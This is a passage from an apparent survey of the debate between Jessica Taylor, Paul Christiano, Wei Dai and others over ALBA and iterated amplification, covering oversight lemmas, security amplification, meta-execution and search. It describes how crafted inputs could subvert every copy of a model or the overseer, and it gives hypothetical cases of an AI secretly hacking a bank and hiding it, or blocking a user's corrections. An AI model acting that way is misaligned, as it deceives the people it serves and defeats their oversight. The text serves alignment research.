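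Christiano denied making that assumption or needing it. Even if the strongest actors formed a perfectly coordinated coalition, a weak actor who stood to gain from open competition would refuse to join without extremely generous terms. Suppose four large companies agree to use only AI systems they can oversee, and a small fifth company expects to overtake them with one that nobody can oversee. The small company has no reason to join unless the others offer it more than it expects to win. Christiano saw no way around this unless the strong actors used force, which he thought reasonably likely. He called alignment "a first line of defense or a complement to approaches like regulation", and agreed that good coordination can make up for technical weakness.

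### What ALBA can copy

Premise 2 depends on what Taylor means by learning. She writes that ALBA copies only the parts of a system's strategy that come from treating the world as feedback loops within feedback loops. Recognising objects qualifies, because there is feedback on whether a system has done it correctly. Elsewhere she defines a learning problem as a task whose output people could score with less than about two weeks of labour. She says ALBA does not cover forms of thought that are hard to learn, such as search and logic.

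Taylor uses philosophy as an example of what feedback can't explain. Suppose developers train a model to judge how much weight to give people not yet born. A philosopher scores its answers, and the model learns to give answers that score well. The scores explain how the model came to agree with the philosopher, but not how the philosopher learned to tell good answers from bad ones without an answer key. Taylor says the person giving the feedback needs a strategy of their own. She also compares an investor, who looks for signs that a project will succeed, with an entrepreneur, who has to reason about the project itself to run it.

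The example is good evidence that feedback does not account for everything people can do, but weaker evidence about the limits of training. A model may learn a way of reasoning on questions where feedback is available and then apply it where there is none, much as astronomers apply physics to galaxies that nobody can visit. Taylor accepts that simple rules of reasoning can generalise like this, but warns that a system selected for doing well on small tasks may be misaligned on large ones. The lack of feedback may therefore limit what developers can check more than what the model can do.

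ALBA also relies on something other than learning, a human overseer. Taylor notices this but treats it as an obstacle to formal analysis, because ALBA aligns learning systems, whereas human reasoning over time is "deliberation rather than learning". The overseer's deliberation is also a reason to doubt premise 2. In AlphaGo Zero, the network learned from targets produced by search. If a person with many copies of a model can work out better answers than the model gives alone, the next model can learn from those answers in the same way. ALBA would then be limited by what its overseer can work out, which could include some philosophy.

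It is also unclear whether short steps of human thought can add up to long deliberation. In the comments under Taylor's post, Wei Dai pointed out that hearing an argument or an explanation changes a person's mind in ways hard or impossible to put into words. If amplification discards, every ten minutes, whatever the person could not write down, it will often fail to reproduce what a brain does over a longer period. Wei Dai thought the same problem affects learning, so ALBA might fall behind even some rivals who use only learning. No one had shown otherwise, so Taylor's heading overstates what was known about ALBA.

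Christiano replied that premise 2 describes ALBA only as it stood. Wei Dai had asked what a realistic aligned AI would look like if ALBA leaves out search and logic. Christiano answered that the design would integrate whatever useful techniques other researchers found, and that search and planning "can be integrated in a straightforward way into ALBA". He expected the main obstacle to be security amplification, making a system built from many calls to a model harder to break than the model itself. ALBA needs that anyway, so he thought search would add little difficulty. He found it harder to say what a useful technique from logic would look like, other than letting the agent run for a while.

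This reply objects to the word "only" in premise 2. If search fits easily into ALBA, Taylor has found a gap in one description of the scheme rather than a limit on the approach. But Christiano did not describe the extension in the thread. Wei Dai wrote that he could not easily see extensions that were obvious to Christiano, and guessed that Taylor had not seen this one either, or she would have mentioned it. He asked Christiano, or anyone else who understood the "straightforward way", to write it out. Christiano's later comparison of amplification with AlphaGo Zero partly does so.

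Another part of the exchange shows why adding search could be difficult. Christiano asked whether he could rationally use a toaster, a physics textbook or a SAT solver made by an engineer less capable than himself, without a philosophical theory of how the engineer thinks. (A SAT solver is a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true.) Wei Dai thought the solver was safe for certain purposes because the user can check its answers. Christiano doubted that the answers would be safe for anything if an arbitrarily powerful adversary chose among the correct ones. Wei Dai asked whether one could at least use them to break encryption.

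Suppose a solver looks for a staff timetable that satisfies 200 written rules, and a million timetables satisfy them. Anyone can confirm that the chosen timetable follows the rules, but that check won't reveal whether the solver picked the one that does the most harm in some way the rules don't mention. A search component can therefore give correct answers every time and still make the whole system misaligned, if the check doesn't cover everything its users care about.

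Ajeya Cotra included this condition in her summary of iterated amplification for Christiano's blog. Developers would use iterated amplification to train each learned component of an AI, in the hope that the whole system stays aligned and performs as well as the best available, "provided that any non-learned components such as search or logic" also preserve alignment and performance when the system is in use.

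Cotra concedes premise 2 for the basic scheme in her proviso, which requires planning to be both aligned and competitive. It is easy to meet one requirement by failing the other. A planner that submits every candidate plan to a careful human reviewer might preserve alignment but would be far too slow. An automatic scorer could be fast enough to match a rival, but its mistakes would determine which plan is chosen. Christiano's "straightforward way" has to meet both requirements at once.

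### Power that feedback does not explain

Premise 3 is that some rivals will gain much of their power in ways that learning from feedback does not explain. Taylor supports it with three cases in which people could have good reason to expect an AI system to be powerful even though they couldn't explain its power as learning.

One is a system organised very much like a human brain. Its builders might expect it to behave like one even if nobody had fully explained the brain's intelligence as a form of learning. ALBA could not be applied to such a system, because ALBA needs to know which learning process to reproduce.

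Another example is a system produced by natural selection in a single large world. Taylor adds that the world must be difficult to split into smaller ones without losing efficiency. If developers could split it that way, they could treat each small world as a separate hypothesis, which would make the process look like ordinary learning. In one large world, the competitors make up each other's environment and nobody can score them separately.

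She returned to this case about a month later in *Autopoietic systems and difficulty of AGI alignment* (2017). An "autopoietic" system maintains and reproduces itself, and she uses the word for systems that also expand and generate new complexity. Her example is an artificial planet that runs evolution at enormous speed until intelligent aliens emerge and develop a civilisation. The result would be extremely unpredictable, and she saw little reason to expect it to be good for humans. Pausing the process occasionally to put a question to humans would help only a little. She put the chance of humanity solving the alignment problem within twenty years at about 1%, and later revised this to 2%.

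The last case is a system built from people's understanding of how to reason. If researchers understood well enough how to draw conclusions from evidence or choose between plans, they could program those methods directly. A hand-written tree search is a modest example, because the programmers know why looking ahead helps and the search works without training.

Christiano agreed that AI has many drivers other than learning, but gave three reasons for concentrating on learning. Learning was already the dominant component of powerful AI, which made it both more urgent and easier to study. It posed a much harder safety problem than the other techniques under discussion. It also appeared to be the "hard part" of analysing evolution, brain-inspired designs and reasoning, because he got stuck on it whenever he tried to analyse them.

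AlphaGo Zero only partly supports the claim that AI systems get their power mainly from learning, because it also relied on search. Even if learning contributes the most to a system's power, a system that only learns can be well behind a rival that also searches. Christiano wrote that an AI made from learning alone was the single most likely possibility, "even though it's not particularly likely". So he too thought powerful AI would probably contain something else.

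Wei Dai asked why learning should pose much harder safety problems than other techniques. Christiano responded to some of his other questions but didn't answer this one. Learning may be harder to make safe because programmers can read the objective of a search they wrote themselves but have to infer a trained network's objective. That would be a reason to study learning first, but it doesn't show that an aligned system could do without the easier techniques.

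Christiano's "hard part" claim is the more direct reply to Taylor's three cases. According to Taylor, Christiano hoped to explain evolution and similar processes in terms of two parts, selection and deliberation, and thought that such an explanation might be all one needs to build aligned versions of them. Natural selection keeps whatever works, as training does, and the creatures it produces can then think for themselves. If one could align both parts, evolution would need no separate treatment. In his reply to Wei Dai, Christiano gave evolution as an example of building an AI "out of learning alone", so he and Taylor disagree partly about what "learning" means. Their substantive disagreement is about whether his analysis would still work in a world that cannot be split, where there is no separate score for each competitor. Neither of them showed whether it would.

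Premise 3 supports the conclusion only if the skills that ALBA can't copy also bring power. It is not obvious that philosophical skill does. In the discussion of Taylor's follow-up, Christiano said that getting particular philosophical questions wrong in the near future did not seem to destroy much value in expectation, and that a competitive system could use a great many hours of human thought later as long as it used few now. On this view, an aligned system could keep up with its rivals first and leave the philosophy for later. Another commenter worried about systems that could produce the most convincing argument for any conclusion and any audience, and thought that people could not be defended against them without solving hard philosophical problems. If so, philosophical skill would matter during the competition too. Whether search and planning bring power doesn't depend on this dispute,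 because programs that use them already win games against programs that don't.

### Which premises are empirical

Premise 3 is mostly an empirical claim about future AI systems. Researchers can test it for a particular system by removing its search and measuring how much weaker it becomes, as they have done with chess networks. The only conceptual question is whether an evolved or brain-like system counts as a counterexample, which depends partly on how broadly we define learning.

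Premise 2 is conceptual when it is about ALBA as Christiano first described it, because a method that aligns only learned components does not cover a separate planner. Christiano's reply depends on whether ALBA would remain aligned and competitive with search added, which is an empirical question.

Premise 1 is partly conceptual and partly empirical. Taylor's theorem holds for every game that meets its conditions, and others cannot copy a locust-like agent and keep their own aims, because of what such an agent values. The empirical questions are whether real competition resembles such a game, how much good actors' values slow them down, and whether powerful actors will coordinate.

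## Iterated amplification and its weak points under attack

Christiano thought the main obstacle to adding search to ALBA was achieving security amplification. ALBA needs security amplification even without search, because each model learns from the one before it, so a weakness in an early model can spread to all the later ones.

### How the algorithm works

Iterated amplification starts with a human, H, and produces a series of models, A[0], A[1], A[2] and so on. It uses two procedures. In Amplify(H, A[n]), H works with many copies of the model A[n], splitting a task into parts, giving the parts to the copies and combining their answers. Distill then trains a new, fast model to reproduce the results of this slow team. The full loop is:

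1. H trains A[0], for example by having it imitate H.
2. H works with copies of the latest model, A[n], which gives the stronger system Amplify(H, A[n]).
3. Distill trains A[n+1], with Amplify(H, A[n]) as the overseer.
4. The loop returns to step 2 with A[n+1] in place of A[n].

Suppose H wants a personal assistant. A[0] learns to answer emails and arrange meetings about as well as H, but it is faster and H can run many copies. H asks one copy to find a time for the weekly meeting, another to order lunch and a third to check the budget, then combines their answers into a better plan than H would have made alone. A[1] learns to produce such a plan directly. In the next round, each copy of A[1] is about as good as the whole previous team.

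A commenter on a summary of the scheme gave a simple example of how quickly the imitated group grows. A[0] is a rock, which contributes nothing, and each later model imitates a team of one human and two copies of the previous model. A[1] therefore imitates one human, A[2] imitates three, and A[n] imitates 2ⁿ − 1. A[20] imitates over a million humans, but running it takes no more compute than running any other model of its size. The compute needed for training is less clear.

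Unlike AlphaGo Zero, iterated amplification has no game rules that define success. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that the goal is instead implicit in how the human splits up questions and combines the answers.

Distill has two versions. In the imitation version, the amplified system does the task and A[n+1] learns to predict its output. In the reward version, used in ALBA, A[n+1] proposes actions, the amplified system rates them, and training makes highly rated actions more likely. An overseer can often recognise a good action that it would not have thought of, so the reward version could produce a more capable model. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their 2018 experiments but suspected that many important applications would need reward.

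### The inductive argument and its weakest step

Christiano's argument that ALBA stays aligned is an informal induction. It starts from the assumption that H is aligned, and relies on two lemmas:

- **Bootstrapping lemma:** if A[n] is aligned, then Amplify(H, A[n]) is also aligned, and it is smarter than the next model it has to train.
- **Oversight lemma:** if an aligned overseer trains a model less smart than itself, the resulting model is aligned.

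Neither lemma has been proved, but if both are true, an aligned A[0] gives an aligned team, which trains an aligned A[1], and so on for any number of rounds.

Christiano thought the weakest step was getting from the overseer's ratings to the model's behaviour. A model that picks the action its overseer rates highest may pick one whose flaw the overseer missed, so the optimisation can be harmful even when the overseer is aligned. Suppose the overseer gives a correct payroll program 9 out of 10. Another program is faster because it skips a rare tax rule, but the overseer doesn't notice and gives it 9.5. Training by reward then favours the second program, even if the overseer would have given it 2 after finding the omission.

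The lemma requires a smarter overseer because such an overseer should miss fewer flaws. But the overseer may also need to know what the model knew when it chose the action. Christiano calls this problem "informed oversight". One of his suggestions is to train a second model that shares weights with the first and explains its decisions. His *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define the property an overseer needs, which is roughly being better informed than any particular simpler computation. An overseer with this property would know about the missing tax rule if the payroll model did. The definition makes the requirement clearer, but it does not show that a team of humans and models would meet it.

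*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how well a similar chain would work, in which each overseer supervises a stronger system that then becomes the next overseer. In its numerical examples, the chain succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, an advantage that would give a chess player an expected score of about 91%. The estimate treats oversight as a game between opponents, whereas Christiano's induction is meant to produce models that never try to beat their overseers. It therefore suggests that not much protection would remain if the induction failed.

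Imitation seems to avoid the weakest step, since training a model to copy its overseer does not reward it for finding the overseer's mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, found this the most interesting part of Christiano's approach. His example was a program that solves Rubik's Cube and secretly uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. As with the staff timetable, checking the solution would not reveal the harm, but an exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would not add the hidden function.

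Yudkowsky, however, doubted that a close enough imitation was practical. It is harder to build a Go program that imitates a historical master so well that scholars can't tell the difference than to build one that beats the master. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. If exact imitation takes more ability than superior performance does, a rival who wants only performance will finish first. An imitation that is only good enough to pass for human could still have any harmful property that people can't detect.

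Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped to use informed oversight and separate methods for preventing rare disasters to train imitations that make plenty of mistakes but never pursue harmful goals. So the imitation version also needs a form of the oversight lemma.

### How errors grow

Even ordinary mistakes can ruin the scheme if each round multiplies them. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, the failures are independent, and one failure among 100 calls spoils the team's result. The chance that all 100 calls succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of results fail. If the next model learns to fail at that rate and H makes 100 calls to it, the chance of success after this second round is 0.905¹⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

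The standard remedy is to do each computation three times and take the majority answer. Lyons analysed this method for computer circuits in 1962, assuming that the voting circuit never fails and that the three modules fail independently. If each module fails with probability p, the majority fails with probability

q = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.1%, q is about three in a million. With voting on each of the 100 calls, about 0.03% of results fail, compared with the model's original 0.1%. Under these assumptions, the failure rate shrinks from round to round if it starts below about one in 300, and grows if it starts above that.

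*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* reports that a system called MAKER used language models to complete a million steps without an error by voting across independent samples. A program can check each step of MAKER's tasks exactly, which is impossible for most of the work that iterated amplification is meant to do.

Christiano uses "reliability amplification" for the more general problem of combining copies of a model that usually behaves well into a system that fails less often. In his 2016 proposal, three copies discuss a decision and each suggests an action. Each copy then votes for all the suggestions it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. The copies need to discuss the decision because open-ended questions rarely have a single right answer that sound copies would agree on without discussion. If there are 99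 good answers and one bad one, and the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's as good, no vote can reduce the error below 1%.

The proposal also requires the copies to agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue. Otherwise, when a task takes many steps, each copy may have its own plan, and choosing one copy's first move can commit the group to that copy for the rest of the task. The copies also need to be about equally able, because a malicious copy much smarter than the other two could win the argument even when it is wrong.

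All this discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the task. Suppose reliability amplification cuts the failure rate by a factor R but lowers capability by Δ, while ordinary amplification raises capability by Δ′ but multiplies the failure rate by R′. Christiano's condition for overall progress is

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, suppose amplification adds three units of capability but makes failures 100 times as common, and each reliability step cuts failures tenfold but removes one unit of capability. Two reliability steps then return the failure rate to its original level and leave a net gain of one unit. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that real systems could meet the condition.

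ALBA has some protection against overseer failures, because a reward-trained model learns from many ratings. If the overseer fails 1% of the time and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the failures change the average reward for an action by at most 0.01, which should not make a terrible action look good. But this holds only if the failures are spread evenly across actions, because an overseer that always misjudges one kind of action will give it the wrong average rating.

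### Inputs that fool every copy

An attacker can search for inputs on which a model fails. If the model fails on 0.1% of inputs and the attacker finds one of them, every copy fails on it and they all vote for the same wrong answer, because the copies have exactly the same weights. Engineers can't assume that programs fail independently even when separate teams write different programs for the same job.

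In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a team of copies of himself. If each copy feels a sudden urge to sabotage the team on one day in a million, the rest of a large team can easily outvote any copies that feel it that day. But if a clever argument would persuade one copy, showing it to ten copies produces ten saboteurs. Security amplification is meant to make the group harder to attack than any one copy.

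His proposed solution is to break every input into pieces too simple to contain an attack. To measure simplicity, he imagines a person making up questions at random by all sorts of methods, and gives a question Q the complexity

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that the person comes up with Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. If the simplest attack on one person is more complex than the simplest questions the group needs to ask, the group can split any dangerous input into safe pieces. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on an individual. Repeating the process, with groups made of groups, should eventually rule out every attack that anyone could find.

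Each split has to produce simpler questions. "When did this happen?" is simpler than "Did this cause the Great Depression?" partly because it comes up in answering many other questions. In Christiano's analysis, a subquestion is simpler if nobody could guess which larger question it came from. If each question has 16 subquestions, each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original.

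Christiano estimated that one person could try about 200,000 random questions a year, and that a team with some skill at finding attacks could test the equivalent of 100 million. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He did not know where between these numbers attacks would appear, and he was sure that complexity could be defined better, so the estimate is more a plan for an experiment than evidence of security.

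Meta-execution is Christiano's procedure for doing this splitting. Copies of the model exchange short messages that can contain pointers to other messages. A copy might receive "the sentence with list of words [x]" and ask questions about [x] without reading the whole sentence. Suppose the model fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a separate copy handles each word and others work with descriptions of the meaning, so perhaps no copy sees the phrase. An attacker would have to get the copies to write the phrase themselves, which is probably harder.

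It is less clear how this would help against an argument that is far more convincing than it should be. Someone still has to judge whether the conclusion follows, even when the text is split into words. Christiano hoped that copies could judge arguments more abstractly, by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] under rules they had agreed to trust. He later added a note that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

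### Safe steps in an unsafe computation

Even if the splitting works and no copy ever sees anything dangerous, the group can still do something harmful, because what it computes depends on how the steps fit together. In Christiano's own example, a copy asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question looks innocent, but together they start a search for the behavior that scores highest on a description that is bound to contain mistakes. That behavior might include preventing the user from correcting the description, since a correction would lower its score.

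In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano suggested asking instead what to do given one's best guess about the user's values. Someone who treats the values as a guess has a reason to check with the user and leave the user in control. Similarly, a copy that asks for the fastest way to make toast should ask about the drawbacks at the same time. Christiano was unsure whether a system could do all its optimisation this way. He expected this approach to need a larger team for the same performance, but hoped that the distilled model would need little more computation to run.

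Eric Langlois gave a more general reason for concern in the comments under *Prize for probable problems*, and Christiano awarded him $3,000 for it. Langlois argued that meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning it can in principle run any program. An input could therefore describe a program, and the copies could run it one harmless step at a time. Similarly, attackers who can't add code to a program can sometimes chain together fragments of its existing code to make it compute whatever they like. William Saunders added that showing each copy less information may also make it harder for the group to notice what is going on. Protecting each copy this way could therefore make the whole system less secure.

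Langlois did not show that such inputs would be easy to find, and most systems that can run any program do not run every program they receive. But his argument rules out the simplest defense of meta-execution, that a group is safe if no member sees a dangerous input.

Yudkowsky objected to the same inference from the parts to the whole. He argued that if good people each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, their goodness has no influence on what the computation does. He asked Christiano how a long succession of agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks, if each worked for a single day, started out knowing only arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky thought they could do it only by running a program that understood the mathematics they didn't, and that they would then be unable to tell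 whether the program was using the method for good or ill.

Christiano accepted that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and denied that his argument was simply that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He argued that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" but the result of particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such pressures, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing those pressures, and then repeat the process. He thought the real disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be broken down, and proposed to settle it by testing simple tasks on which the two sides made different predictions.

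This answers the objection that the logic is faulty, but the bootstrapping lemma now also requires whoever directs the team to recognise dangerous combinations of steps. Christiano thought it conceivable that a sufficiently paranoid person could already do this, but he was mainly counting on theoretical progress in understanding which kinds of optimisation cause trouble.

### The translation example

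Wei Dai objected that breaking tasks into small pieces loses knowledge that people can't write down. A bilingual person can translate a sentence from French to English but can't write down everything they know about the two languages. They learned much of it from examples and can use it only by reading the whole sentence. Under meta-execution, no single copy reads the whole sentence, so the translation gets worse. Christiano accepted that after enough rounds the system might know no French and be able to suggest only that someone consult a dictionary.

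Wei Dai argued that the same is true of being helpful. To help someone, a person interprets an ambiguous request, forms a picture of what the user cares about, and weighs the request against the user's other interests and the need to keep the user in control. People can't fully explain how they do any of this. Developers therefore face a dilemma:

- If the pieces are small, people can check that they contain no attack, but the overseer becomes too literal and loses skills that nobody can articulate.
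- If the pieces are large, the overseer keeps those skills, but also keeps the human weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

Christiano awarded this argument $5,000, the largest share of his prize. He replied that he would break tasks down anyway and accept the loss. This leaves what he calls an "impoverished overseer", which can answer only the billion or so most common questions. All its answers could in principle fit in a giant table. Christiano hoped that enough copies of this overseer, given time, could still reason their way to any conclusion, and could learn French from books and people as a traveller would. The system would then store what it had learned and use it to translate.

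Wei Dai answered that if the system has to learn language and helpfulness from outside sources, it is unclear what amplification adds to ordinary machine learning. Dai added that learning from outside people raises the same dilemma, because large pieces of conversation could corrupt either side and small pieces leave out what the system needs to know.

Christiano replied that the system could misunderstand people quite often without becoming dangerous. Suppose a user asks for money and the AI secretly hacks into a bank, not realising that the user would object. Christiano classed this as a failure of competence that should be easy to avoid. It would be a failure of alignment if the AI hid the hacking because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought preventing such deliberate evasion was much more feasible than preventing every misunderstanding. This makes the first half of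 the dilemma less threatening to safety, provided that even an overly literal overseer can recognise deliberate evasion.

The case that the amplified system would be competitive is weaker. A rival can train a network directly on millions of translated sentences, while the amplified system would first have to learn linguistics and then apply it. A commenter noted that machine learning could already produce a good translator but not a model that rebuilds the skill from linguistics. More generally, amplification may require learning an intermediate skill that is harder to learn than the final one. Christiano excluded copying human expertise from the techniques he was trying to match, and said that the problems such copying raises may not all have clean answers. Even a rival that only learns could therefore have an advantage, as Wei Dai had suspected.

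### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop can learn anything when the overseer can split up a problem but not solve it. They used five puzzles, with instances that grew to 64 elements. In one, the model received a permutation, a rule that sends each of 64 items to another, and had to find where an item would end up after up to 63 applications. A short program served as H. To get the result of 20 applications, for example, it queried the model for the result of ten, and then for the result of ten more from there.

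A second model learned to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers, so the program had to be called less often. The main model learned by imitating the amplified system. The researchers updated a single model continuously instead of training a separate A[n] for each round, so the target improved along with the model.

For comparison, they trained a model on the same puzzles with the correct answers supplied. It needed tens of millions of examples. The amplified version needed far fewer calls to the program:

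| Puzzle | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|
| Evaluating a variable defined by a chain of assignments | 6,000 |
| Applying a permutation repeatedly | 7,000 |
| Adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |
| Finding the label of the tree that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Finding the shortest path in a network | 24,000 |

The amplified version solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because it had to generate its own training targets. By Christiano's standard, a constant overhead of this size would be disappointing if it persisted in larger systems. But the amplified version was compared with a method that already had the correct answers, which no developer would have for the tasks amplification is meant for.

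The results also show errors building up. The amplified system answered questions at each level slightly less accurately than the model answered questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers at once. This drop in accuracy stayed small enough for training to succeed. Some of the splitting rules included checks, which may have helped. In the network puzzle, the program tested whether a suggested next point was connected to the current one, and returned a question mark if it wasn't.

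The trained model could find a faster, more holistic method than following the program's steps, much as AlphaGo Zero's policy can pick moves without search. This offers some hope for tasks that are inefficient to split up. But it doesn't solve the translation problem, because the model still learns from the team's answers and will copy any poor translations among them.

The researchers acknowledged that replacing the human with a program avoids the question of whether people can break down real tasks. The experiments also used puzzles with known answers, trained the model by imitation instead of reward, and had no attacker. They support the claim that the loop can be stable and need fairly little compute, but they don't test the two lemmas for anything resembling a personal assistant.

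### Decomposition in recent language models

More recent systems use parts of the loop to improve performance. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one language model to split a question into subquestions without solving them. The subquestions then guide a second model as it learns through reinforcement learning to solve the full question. Unlike in meta-execution, the second model sees the whole question, so it can use skills that would be lost if it saw only the parts, but an input that fools it can also reach it intact.

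*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a training method called "Distillation and Amplification", but it resembles Christiano's scheme mostly in name. A larger outside model, DeepSeek, supplies five million examples of using software tools over many steps. For each correct command, the developers add three wrong ones, such as a flight booking for a date in the past, and train the smaller model to recognise the errors. They also train it to correct its own failed attempts after reading a critique. This may well reduce ordinary mistakes. But the teacher is a stronger model that already exists, whereas in Christiano's loop each overseer is a team of weaker models that has to stay aligned while training a model more capable than any of its members.

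## Search carried out inside amplification

The puzzles in the 2018 experiments came with rules for splitting each question into easier ones, but for many problems nobody knows such a rule. A chemist looking for a new catalyst tries ideas until one works, and often can't say where the good idea came from. Wei Dai doubted that an amplified team could break this kind of creative insight down into steps.

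Christiano answered that nobody needs to break it down. If a reinforcement learner can learn to be creative by trial and error, the amplified team can do the same by generating a very large number of candidates, evaluating them and keeping the best. Distillation then trains the next model to produce the winner directly. This gives amplification the same structure as reinforcement learning. In both, a process makes many attempts, a score separates the good from the bad, and training moves the model towards the good ones. Christiano added that this is clear only if we ignore alignment. The difficult part is to run such a search without harmful optimisation.

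If the idea works, it answers part of Taylor's objection, because the search happens during training.

### Searching for a string of bits

Wei Dai thought that the search would make amplification exponentially slow. William Saunders replied that the team does not have to do the whole search in one step, and explained why using a problem about strings of bits. The problem is to find a string s of zeros and ones such that F(s, t) = 1, where F is a fixed test and t is a given input. For example, t could be a list of deliveries, each bit of s could be a yes-or-no choice about the route, and F could check whether every parcel arrives on time.

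Each extra bit doubles the number of strings. A ten-bit search takes up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks, and a 20-bit search takes up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. With these lengths, Saunders's method works as follows:

1. The team solves many ten-bit problems by trying all 1,024 strings.
2. Distillation trains a model on the results until it can solve a ten-bit problem in one call.
3. The team moves on to 20-bit problems and goes through the 1,024 possible first halves. Once the first ten bits are fixed, the other ten are a ten-bit problem, so one call shows whether that first half extends to a solution. The search takes about 1,024 calls.
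4. The next model learns to solve 20-bit problems in one call, and the team moves on to 30 bits.

By the tenth round, the team would solve each 100-bit problem with about 1,024 calls, while a direct search would need up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ checks. Christiano pointed out that AlphaZero handles its enormous game tree the same way.

Training still takes a lot of computation. If each round needs a million solved problems, it uses about a billion calls. That is far too many for a single 20-bit problem, which a direct search settles in about a million checks, but training is worthwhile when there are many similar problems or the strings are too long to search directly.

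Errors are also less of a problem here than in most uses of amplification. If the model reports a false solution, the team can catch it by running F. But any solution the model overlooks is lost. If it overlooks another 1% in each round, it will miss about 10% of solutions after ten rounds.

One of the 2018 puzzles was a small version of this problem. The task was to sum a function over every string that matches a pattern, and a pattern with six open positions matches 64 strings. Filling one open position with a 0 or a 1 splits the question into two easier ones. OpenAI noted that combining the pieces of these puzzles by hand would take exponential effort, yet the amplified model learned to solve all of them. This is encouraging, but a computer can list 64 strings instantly, so the experiment did not test whether the method keeps working when there are too many candidates to list.

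The method depends most on step 2. If a model could always tell whether the beginning of a string, of any length, extends to a solution, it could find a 20-bit solution in 20 calls by settling one bit at a time. With longer strings, the same procedure would solve nearly every puzzle whose answers are easy to check and break most encryption, which computer scientists widely believe no efficient method can do. The savings must therefore come from regularities in the particular test F that the network can learn.

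### Shortcuts that do not transfer

Wei Dai gave an example of a regularity that the network learns but the team cannot use. Suppose the network has learned that the first bit of s is almost always the parity of t, which is 1 if t contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Using this regularity halves the number of checks on a ten-bit problem, from 1,024 to 512.

The team now has to solve an 11-bit problem. It asks one copy of the model for a solution that starts with 0 and another copy for one that starts with 1. Each question already fixes the first bit, which is the only bit the shortcut helps with. Each copy therefore needs up to 1,024 checks for the other ten bits, and the team needs up to 2,048, as many as if the model had learned nothing. The network's weights contain information that would halve the search, but the team can't use it because the copies can't describe how they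 solve ten-bit problems. The translator's knowledge of French was inaccessible for the same reason.

Saunders's solution was to train the model to answer one more question: how likely is a search of this branch to find a solution? The team asks it about both branches and searches the more promising one first. If the estimates pick the correct branch 95% of the time, the average cost is about

0.95 × 1,024 + 0.05 × 2,048 ≈ 1,075 checks

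Choosing a branch at random would take 1,536 checks on average. Both averages assume that searching a branch always takes the full 1,024 checks. The worst case is still 2,048 checks. Saunders compared the estimates that guide the choice of branch to the value function in a tree search.

Wei Dai objected that this works only if the developers know in advance what form the shortcut takes. The model might instead have learned to run some algorithm G on t to produce a list of complete guesses, and then to check them in order. A question about branches would not reveal that.

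Saunders gave two answers. First, the team needs only enough shortcuts to make the problems a little longer in each round with reasonable resources. The move predictor in the original AlphaGo had not learned everything its human experts knew, but it had learned enough to guide the search. Second, a network that can run G on ten-bit problems might also run it on longer ones. Simple forms of deep reinforcement learning were bad at such generalisation, but Saunders pointed to designs meant to do better, such as the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory.

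He accepted that there might be a range of ability in which an unaligned agent can solve a problem directly and an aligned one can't. He did not think this would matter if aligned systems could get past that range. But it matters a great deal to a developer whose rivals are already in that range, because losing customers or influence there may prevent the developer from getting past it.

Some problems have no pattern to learn, such as finding an input that produces a given cryptographic hash. A hash function turns an input into a scrambled string of fixed length, and changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. Suppose F(s, t) = 1 only when the hash of s is t. Neither choice of first bit is more likely to lead to a solution, so the best estimate gives both branches the same probability, and a million solved ten-bit problems don't help with a 20-bit one. Saunders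 considered this case out of scope because humans couldn't solve it either. Christiano was likewise content for amplification to fail at any task where the reinforcement learner also fails. A rival's only possible advantage here is more computing power, since it too has to try the strings one by one.

Wei Dai noted that this standard depends on which reinforcement learners we have in mind. There is no known task that all of them are unable to solve. The cases in doubt are problems with regularities that a rival's network can discover and use at any length, but that the amplified team has no question to reveal. Saunders thought someone should look for a concrete example, preferably one that people can solve. Without one, we can't tell how much performance the method would lose.

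### Work that does not fit into short pieces

A commenter on Christiano's approach raised a related problem about memory. Many searches have what the commenter called "wide" state, meaning that what to try next depends on the current candidate, the earlier ones, and past judgments about where to look. Sometimes this state can be written down compactly. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as allocating a budget under fixed limits, keeps everything it needs in one table, so a worker can do one step and hand the table to the next worker. The commenter expected people to understand the whole procedure in such cases well enough not to worry about its alignment.

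Creative work in science and engineering seems different. A scientist who takes over a project may need a week to digest what others have found. If every worker lasts only a week, each spends it reading and is then replaced by someone who has to start again.

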